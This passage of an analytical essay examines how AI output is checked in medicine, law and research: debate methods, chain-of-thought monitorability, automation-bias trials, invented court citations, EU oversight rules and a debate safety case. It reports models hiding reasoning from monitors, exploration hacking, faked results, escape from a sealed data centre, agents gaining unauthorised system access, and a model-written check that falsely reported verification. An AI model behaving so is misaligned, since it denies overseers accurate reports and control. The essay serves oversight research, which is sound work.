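The second layer gives an auditor more to read, but it brought accuracy on the medical claims close to guessing. Smaller models did seem to benefit from a tree. With the 70B model as judge, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 54.5% to 63.6% on the medical claims, but the 70B model scored 76.0% by answering alone. When the 8B model judged its own arguments, it reached only 56.0%.

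The tree could still be worth a seven-point loss of accuracy on medical claims if it helped a doctor catch more errors than it caused. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured only the accuracy of the system's verdicts.

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, use advocates to grade the answers of AI models. In one version, several advocates defend each answer at the same time. In the other, each answer has one advocate, and the argument continues until it settles or uses up its budget. A judge then decides, optionally with a jury. Harrasse and colleagues report closer agreement with human graders than earlier methods achieved, and less bias towards an answer's position or length. Both are useful in a grader, but agreement with people measures only the verdict, as accuracy does for PROCLAIM and ART, and closer agreement is a fault where the human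 graders were wrong. It also doesn't establish that the advocates' speeches help anyone find a bad verdict.

### A map of a legal dispute

An argument map can be useful without producing a verdict. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI model map a US Supreme Court case. The Court had to decide whether a disability-rights campaigner was entitled to sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there. The model extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of legal briefs, along with 52 links where one argument attacked another and 40 where one supported another.

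One of these attacks concerned an earlier ruling. The hotel argued that the ruling counts missing information as an injury only if it leads to further harm, while the campaigner argued that it treats discrimination as an injury in itself. The model supplied a quotation from each brief, and a lawyer can look both up in minutes. She would then know exactly where the two sides disagree, which is valuable in 164 pages, but she would still have to decide which reading is right.

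The model also wrote a program to check the map. The program confirmed that every link joined two arguments listed in the file, a test that an invented argument would also pass. It then printed that the order of the arguments was consistent with the order in which the briefs were filed. The published code gives each brief a place in that order but never compares the places, so it would print the same message for any map. An auditor who read only the printout would not know that the order had never been checked.

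### Reasoning the model writes down

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, but it may not show how they reached the answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something that should not matter. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and diagnoses heart failure. A researcher then adds a line stating that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and the model now diagnoses pneumonia. If its reasoning discusses only the chest X-ray, it has left out what changed the answer. Bowers and Ludäscher cite experiments in which models explicitly denied using information that they had demonstrably used.

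Until recently, hard problems gave auditors some view of a model's reasoning, because a model that needed written steps to solve one had to show at least some of its working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested new models before release for this dependence on written steps and for related properties. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

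*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and other tasks may give different results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks, including puzzles, and put the task length at which Astra succeeds 50% of the time between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

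If these estimates are roughly right, an auditor can no longer assume that the model had to write out its reasoning to answer a hard question. A short chain of thought accompanying a difficult diagnosis may be a summary of the model's reasoning, or a justification for an answer it had already reached.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could do this only poorly. By December, according to 凤凰网's account of the AISI results, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content that AISI explicitly told them to omit, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In separate tests, OpenAI found that AI agents wrote noticeably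 less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. A hospital that tells its AI system about an audit may therefore get a thinner record of the system's reasoning.

### Why better models may leave worse records

The decline appears to be partly a side effect of making models better. Models first learn to predict text in pretraining, and developers track their progress by perplexity, which falls as predictions become more accurate. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, could make models better at controlling their chains of thought.

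Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can read a model. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so. Wang and colleagues still expect chains of thought to become less informative as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges every leading developer to publish its own figures. If a hospital replaces its AI system with a more accurate one, the new system could make fewer errors but leave less informative reasoning to examine when it makes one.

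Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its answer. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. But a chain of thought can predict an answer without explaining it. A long argument for pneumonia predicts a diagnosis of pneumonia very well, even if the model chose that diagnosis because of the colleague's opinion.

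An auditor can still learn from a chain of thought. If it mentions the colleague's opinion, she has a possible influence to investigate, but she can't rule out that influence just because the opinion isn't mentioned. Monitoring chains of thought for bad intentions has the same limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because a model that intends to misbehave may write that intention down, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

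### Auditing claims or auditing motives

A debate transcript can show whether an argument holds up against objections without showing why the model gave its answer. In most debate experiments, researchers assigned each debater a side, so its arguments were not its reasons for taking that side. PROCLAIM's debaters argued for both sides of the same claim, and the models in Google DeepMind's debate training kept part of their reasoning private. A judge can still check whether a disputed line of mathematics is correct.

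Bowers and Ludäscher take this as a reason to audit what an AI system claims and set aside how it "thinks". Their clearest example is the number 474,397,531, which their AI model claimed was prime. The model supported the claim with a certificate, which starts by breaking up the number just below it:

474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

The certificate also includes a second number, called the witness. When the witness is raised to the power 474,397,530 and the result is divided by 474,397,531, the remainder must be 1. The remainder must not be 1 when the exponent is first divided by any one of 2, 3, 5 or 251. If the witness meets these conditions, a theorem guarantees that 474,397,531 is prime. Anyone can run the test on a computer, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model found the witness by careful reasoning or by luck.

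I find this persuasive when the claim settles the question. A doctor who wants to know whether a trial included patients with kidney disease should read the trial, and the model's chain of thought adds nothing. The approach also still works as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because it doesn't depend on written reasoning.

An answer can be slanted even though every claim in it is true. Suppose two drugs work about equally well, and an AI system has a hidden tendency to favour one manufacturer. For each patient, it recommends that company's drug, cites real trials and describes them accurately. An auditor who checks every claim will find nothing wrong. An opponent in a debate could point to the other drug, but the judge would see two reasonable options and no error. Over thousands of patients, the hospital's prescribing would favour that manufacturer without anyone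 having chosen this.

Motives matter even more when an AI system acts on its own, since the same action can be an accident or part of a plan. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability. They open with the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days working to gain unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators of such an incident want to know what the agents were trying to do, and they couldn't learn that from a list of accurate statements.

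For the drug recommendations, an auditor can rerun past cases with the manufacturers' names swapped and count how often the recommendation changes. This would reveal the preference even if no chain of thought ever mentioned it. But the auditor has to already suspect that the manufacturer's name affects the recommendations, and the hospital has to have kept the patient data and the exact version of the model that made each recommendation.

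## What happens when professionals rely on AI output

In hospitals and law firms, the usual check on an AI system's answer is a professional who reads it and decides whether to use it. She often has little time, and nobody is arguing against the answer to point out its weak step. Researchers have tested this check by giving doctors AI advice that contained known errors. Court records show how lawyers' checks have failed.

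### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose recommendations contained no errors.

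The 76.1% includes the three cases where both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were equally hard, accuracy on the other three fell from about 90% to about 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. On the three altered cases, one group saw a wrong answer and the other saw a right one, so some of the gap may come from the second group being helped rather than the first being misled. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that such training doesn't prevent these mistakes, but it can't show whether the training reduces them.

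A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have reached it on her own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions for every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if she could see it and 38.8% of the time if she couldn't. Most of the matches may therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

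The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. But the doctors could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic.

In a trial with kidney cases, doctors seldom seemed to be misled but often ignored good advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to record their diagnoses before seeing a suggestion from GPT-5, as reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

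The risk when GPT-5 was wrong could be well above 1 in 69, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor and could not have misled her. The evidence that doctors missed corrections is clearer, and rejecting good advice can also harm patients. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis among its top three 77.1% of the time, while doctors who had seen its suggestions reached 57.5%, up from 25.4% before.

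Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

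### How often errors occur, and who notices them

Researchers plant many errors so that they can measure how professionals respond to them. Errors may be much rarer in actual use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses, or 3.4%. Some of these errors were easy to spot, such as reading "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". Others required local knowledge to spot. For example, the system flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

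A hospital can't infer from an AI system's low error rate how many of the errors its doctors will catch. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements and did no better when the stakes were higher. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none.

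Specialists working in their own field seem to do better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant false statements. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually identified such errors, many of which were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. But the 6.5% figure also came from cardiologists, so it excludes any error that none of them noticed.

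Ashoo, a doctor himself, points out that doctors can look up a cited study in minutes. But to check whether the AI system combined several studies correctly, they may have to read all the studies, weigh them against each other and reach their own conclusion. By then, the system has saved them very little work.

### Explanations and lists of alternatives

If doctors can't redo the AI's work, a better explanation might help them decide when to trust it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's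 mistakes in place.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

(The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where it wasn't.)

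Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who got a bare answer. Some of the reasoning's advantage came from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed many of the cases where AI could make a difference. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the cases with step-by-step reasoning, so the 30% could change a lot with different cases.

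The result for the list is more surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The list also gave no argument against its first diagnosis. A debater defending another diagnosis would have to explain why the first one is wrong, but this experiment did not test the effect of such an explanation.

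### Critiques and warnings from AI

A trial with American doctors came closer to debate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to diagnose a case separately from the doctor, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise every diagnosis either had listed. Some of the 70 doctors saw GPT-4's opinion first, and the others gave their own first. Reviewers graded the answers on evidence and next steps as well as diagnosis. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

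Among the doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read GPT-4's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The overall effect was positive, but nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident, which doesn't help in the 12 cases where the score fell.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the critique, because the doctors also saw GPT-4's own diagnoses. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4, which suggests the format mattered. But the doctors in the earlier trial also had less experience with AI. In that trial, 32% had never used a generative AI system, compared with 8% in the later one.

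GPT-4 was also a weak critic. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time. When GPT-4 answered first, the lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases. GPT-4 didn't always follow its instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. If it copies her list, it is less likely to raise a disease she missed. In 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first, the system also left out the joint analysis.

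In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green signal. The score and signal were based on the average rating from three other AI models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

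This is the most direct evidence that a second AI opinion can help doctors deal with wrong advice. But the doctors saw both the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. A doctor who sees a warning colour also knows to look harder, but not where. None of these trials had one AI system argue for a diagnosis while another argued against it, so the evidence on how doctors would judge a debate still comes from experiments with lay judges on other subjects.

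### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence from courts concerns much simpler AI tools. American judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial may see a risk score from a tool such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). These tools use facts such as age and criminal record to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on these tools and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

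The tools predict better than chance, though not very well. In studies of six pretrial tools, a defendant who went on to offend or miss court had a 64% to 73% chance of scoring higher than one who didn't.

In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time. They were not significantly more or less accurate about who would reoffend than judges without the recommendations. The 70% figure is not in itself evidence of deference, because the judges would often have made the same decision anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance, and in one Virginia study the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

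Some judges overrode the advice for poor reasons. In a study of 62 judges, those who made better decisions than the algorithm were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had to find in the case reports. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of risk. Letting judges overrule the tool therefore improves decisions only if they know which extra facts matter.

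Researchers also lack ground truth for many of these decisions. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. In their simulation, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges using such tools have achieved far less, but the simulated algorithm replaced judges' decisions instead of advising them.

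Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded AI systems that draft documents or find precedents. A risk score is a single number based on a few recorded facts, whereas a chatbot can write ten persuasive pages. A judge's response to a risk score is therefore weak evidence of how she would respond to a chatbot's writing.

### Court filings with invented citations

In research trials, the researchers know where the errors are, so they can measure how often professionals catch them. Court cases can't provide such a rate, because they come to light only when somebody notices the error, and nobody counts the filings that a lawyer corrected in time or the fabrications that no one found. The cases can show who was supposed to check the AI output and what that person did instead.

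Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases invented by AI systems. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court decisions involving such material, and courts have kept finding it since. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

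A search of a legal database is enough to expose an invented case, so these failures happened because the people responsible did not look.

Courts also have several chances to catch such an error. The lawyer who drafts a document should read the cases, colleagues who sign it are responsible for its contents, the other side has a reason to challenge it, and the judge can look up anything she relies on. All but one of these checks failed in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The trial judge's order refusing to reopen the divorce cited two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order for the judge to sign. On appeal, the wife pointed out the fictitious cases, and the husband's lawyer responded with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

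The wife's objection directed the court to one false claim it could check, which is what an opponent is supposed to do in debate theory. But she had to appeal to do this. Someone without a lawyer might not have recognised the problem, and then the order would have stood.

A second signature can fail as a check if the second signer has no time to read the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

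The penalties can be much larger. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs, after he relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, to cover that work, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

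Errors are harder to catch when the cited case is real. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the decisions he had cited. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written rules for using AI and trained over 200 staff. The court fined him $2,500 and did not fine the firm. Searching for the case names would not have revealed the problem in the corrected version. Someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the argument, and neither the rules nor the training ensured that anyone did.

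### A consulting report for the Australian government

Consultants' reports have no opposing lawyer to check them. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the computer system the department used to apply penalties to people on welfare. The Associated Press reported that October that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee because the report cited academic work that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

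Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. Instead, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He knew the field well enough to be suspicious, and could confirm his suspicion by looking for the book.

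The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the original report presented invented sources as evidence, and readers can't use those to test the recommendations. The case also doesn't show how many other reports have similar errors that went unnoticed because nobody with the right expertise read them.

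### Three chatbots as a jury

Anyone could eventually establish that the sources in the Georgia and Deloitte cases did not exist, but there was no similar way to check the verdict of a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in the trial of Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old. Another student had demanded money from a 15-year-old boy while Justus stood nearby. The jurors had to decide whether Justus had intended to help with the robbery or was merely present.

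Law students argued both sides, and the models received the testimony and arguments as text. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit because the evidence did not prove that Justus shared the robber's intent. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise, based it on a case in which he had defended a teenager. The judge had quickly convicted the teenager, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction.

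The contrast doesn't show that either the chatbots or the human judge was wrong. The students' unscripted testimony differed from the evidence in the original case, which a judge decided without a jury. The appeal doesn't settle whether the defendant did it, because an appeal court normally reviews whether the evidence was sufficient for a conviction and doesn't decide guilt afresh.

The trial had two opposing advocates and more than one judge, as debate theory recommends. Discussion among the jurors was a further check, and it led ChatGPT to change its position, but no one knows whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. The three models may also have agreed because they interpret the law in similar ways. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noted that models that described themselves as undecided gave confidence scores of around 0.55. If that meant a 55% chance of guilt, they should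 have voted to acquit, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even a perfect debate does not prevent a judge from misapplying this standard and reaching the wrong verdict.

### Businesses that check AI with AI

Some UK business leaders already use one AI system to check the facts in another's output, according to a survey by the research company GWI reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders surveyed, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. The consequences they reported included delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

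These figures show that managers are familiar with the problem, but the figures aren't error rates. The leaders were describing their own experience, and one bad decision in a year would count the same as 50. The figures also don't measure whether a second AI system prevented any mistakes. A second system could have caught an invented book or court case if it searched a catalogue, but if it only judged whether the text sounded right, it might have accepted the same plausible error as the first.

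A company also needs to decide what happens when the two systems give different answers. In the traffic-light trial, a doctor saw the warning and made the decision. If a manager asks a second chatbot and accepts its answer without checking it, the decision still rests on an unchecked answer.

### Logs and human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these checks for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many AI-based medical devices, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness, prioritise emergency patients, or help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. A chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief or a consultant uses to write a report generally doesn't count as high-risk, so the Act would not have required these checks in most of the cases described above.

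For high-risk systems, the main duties on records and oversight are:

- **Logs:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it operated. The company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Design for oversight:** the supplier must build the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
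- **Supervisors:** the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and courts, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An organisation that wants to rely on these duties in December 2026 therefore has to confirm which timetable applies to its system.

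Logs would help an auditor establish which version of a system a hospital used and what happened when. For most systems, however, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their exact contents. A log could meet the Act's requirements without recording whether the doctor read the cited study or simply clicked "accept", which was the most important fact in the legal cases.

The duty of oversight has a similar weakness. A hospital could give its supervisors a course like the one the doctors in Pakistan took, and they might still adopt many of the system's errors. The hospital could check this as the researchers did, by planting known errors in simulated cases and counting how many its own doctors catch. The Act doesn't expressly require such a test.

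## Why good average accuracy does not settle a high-stakes decision

A hospital could plant known errors in simulated cases to measure what share of them its check catches. Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The check would miss 100 wrong answers and reject 475 right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
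|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,025 | 475 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 |

Of the 9,125 accepted answers, 100 (about 1.1%) are wrong, compared with 5% before the check. More than half of the 875 rejected answers are right, and somebody has to spend time on those too.

Whether 1.1% is good enough depends on how much harm the 100 errors would cause. Errors in meeting summaries will misinform a few people, but errors in vasopressor doses could seriously harm up to 100 patients. Before relying on the check, the hospital needs what safety engineers call a safety case, an argument that leads from the error rate to the resulting harm.

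### The debate safety case

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and carmakers and health services later adopted them. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a system trained by debate. Their sketch describes what a developer would have to show, but much of the evidence does not exist yet.

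In their scenario, an AI company uses a model to do AI research. One copy advises the developers and cannot run any code. Another works in the sealed data centre for about 12 hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They worry that the model might fake its results, smuggle out malicious code or escape. Their argument that it won't do serious harm consists of four claims:

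1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays the game that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Playing well here means that neither debater could earn much more by changing its strategy. If further training brings little improvement, the debaters may have reached that point. But a model could also stop improving because of exploration hacking, which means that it avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might never raise a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it.

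The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep Alice as she is and train only Bob further. If he still can't reduce her reward much, she was probably not holding back. Another is to have a trusted model write many answers and take the best. The debaters should have found an answer at least that good. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

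The claim that good play leads to right answers is hard to test because people need debate for questions whose answers they can't check directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which the debaters write out every possible argument and reply, and people judge every branch. The developer has to show that real debates give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers would mostly be true.

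Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these, and the second could fail even with unlimited time. A debater might use a word with different meanings in different branches, and judges who each see only one branch would not notice. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may also be hard to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good enough human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the whole case.

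To keep the error rate low while the model is in use, the developers put every answer and action to debate and retrain the model at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. They test the finished paper more strictly: another version of the model, trained as a checker, debates several times whether the paper contains anything untrue, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

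The last claim links the error rate to harm. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judges would miss, so they assume that every remaining error is as damaging as it could be. They argue that sabotage would require many bad actions in a single run. Suppose it requires ten, and a run has 1,000 actions with an average error rate of 0.1%. The expected number of errors is one, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million.

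Ten runs with one error each have the same average as nine flawless runs and one with ten errors. The developer therefore needs more than an average to rule out clustered errors. Buhl and colleagues note that their argument also fails if separate runs can coordinate, and copies of the same model might do that without communicating.

### Why the sketch is limited to low stakes

The sketch includes a formula for the total loss over T decisions. As in Christiano's definition of low stakes, ρ is the most value that one decision can destroy and k is the number of decisions before retraining. The share of errors that remains after training is ε′. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

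ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term covers the damage done before retraining catches up. Four times as many decisions only double it, so it shrinks as a share of the total loss. The second term covers errors that debate keeps missing, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of 1% and 10,000 decisions, it comes to 100ρ, where ρ is the damage from one worst-case decision. A company can accept that loss if ρ is a wasted day in a sealed data centre, but a hospital can't accept losing 100 patients' lives.

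In a high-stakes setting, by definition, even a few errors are intolerable. Developers also can't rely on retraining to keep the error rate low, because retraining comes after the harm. So they would have to show before release that the model will behave the same way in use, even when it meets unfamiliar cases, and that it wasn't only pretending to be honest during training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest, without much confidence, some ways to extend the argument. One is to debate several candidate actions before the model takes any. In intensive care, this would mean a debate over each proposed dose before the pump starts. That could prevent many errors, but the patient would still receive any wrong dose that passed. Another suggestion is to search for situations in which the model would behave badly and use them to make training more like deployment.

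They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes would be more severe, so the remaining errors would be minor. But in the study of false statements that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques do not make the argument strong even for low stakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write one to justify a system that already exists. This criticism would apply fully to a hospital that bought a dosing tool, measured its accuracy and only then asked what a wrong dose would do to a patient, but it applies less to the sealed data centre, which limits the damage by design.

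### Where the errors fall

An average error rate does not depend on which answers are wrong. Suppose a wrong answer would be fatal for 100 of the 10,000 questions. If the 100 errors that pass the check are spread randomly across all the questions, about one will be fatal. If they all occur on those 100 questions, every one will be fatal. The error rate among accepted answers is 1.1% in both cases. Average-case reliability is how often a system is right on typical questions, and worst-case reliability is how much harm it could do on any question it might be asked.

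A malicious system would place its errors where they do the most harm and the check is weakest. Ordinary training can also move errors towards the check's weak points, though not necessarily towards the greatest harm. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, gave an example from Go on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, if a judge knows common drugs well but rare ones poorly, training against that judge would remove a model's errors about common drugs and leave those about rare ones.

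An error rate also applies only to the kind of question it was measured on. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from about 2022, when he was working on a Google DeepMind model called Sparrow. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they trained it on poetry too, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Today's models generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely too much on that generalisation.

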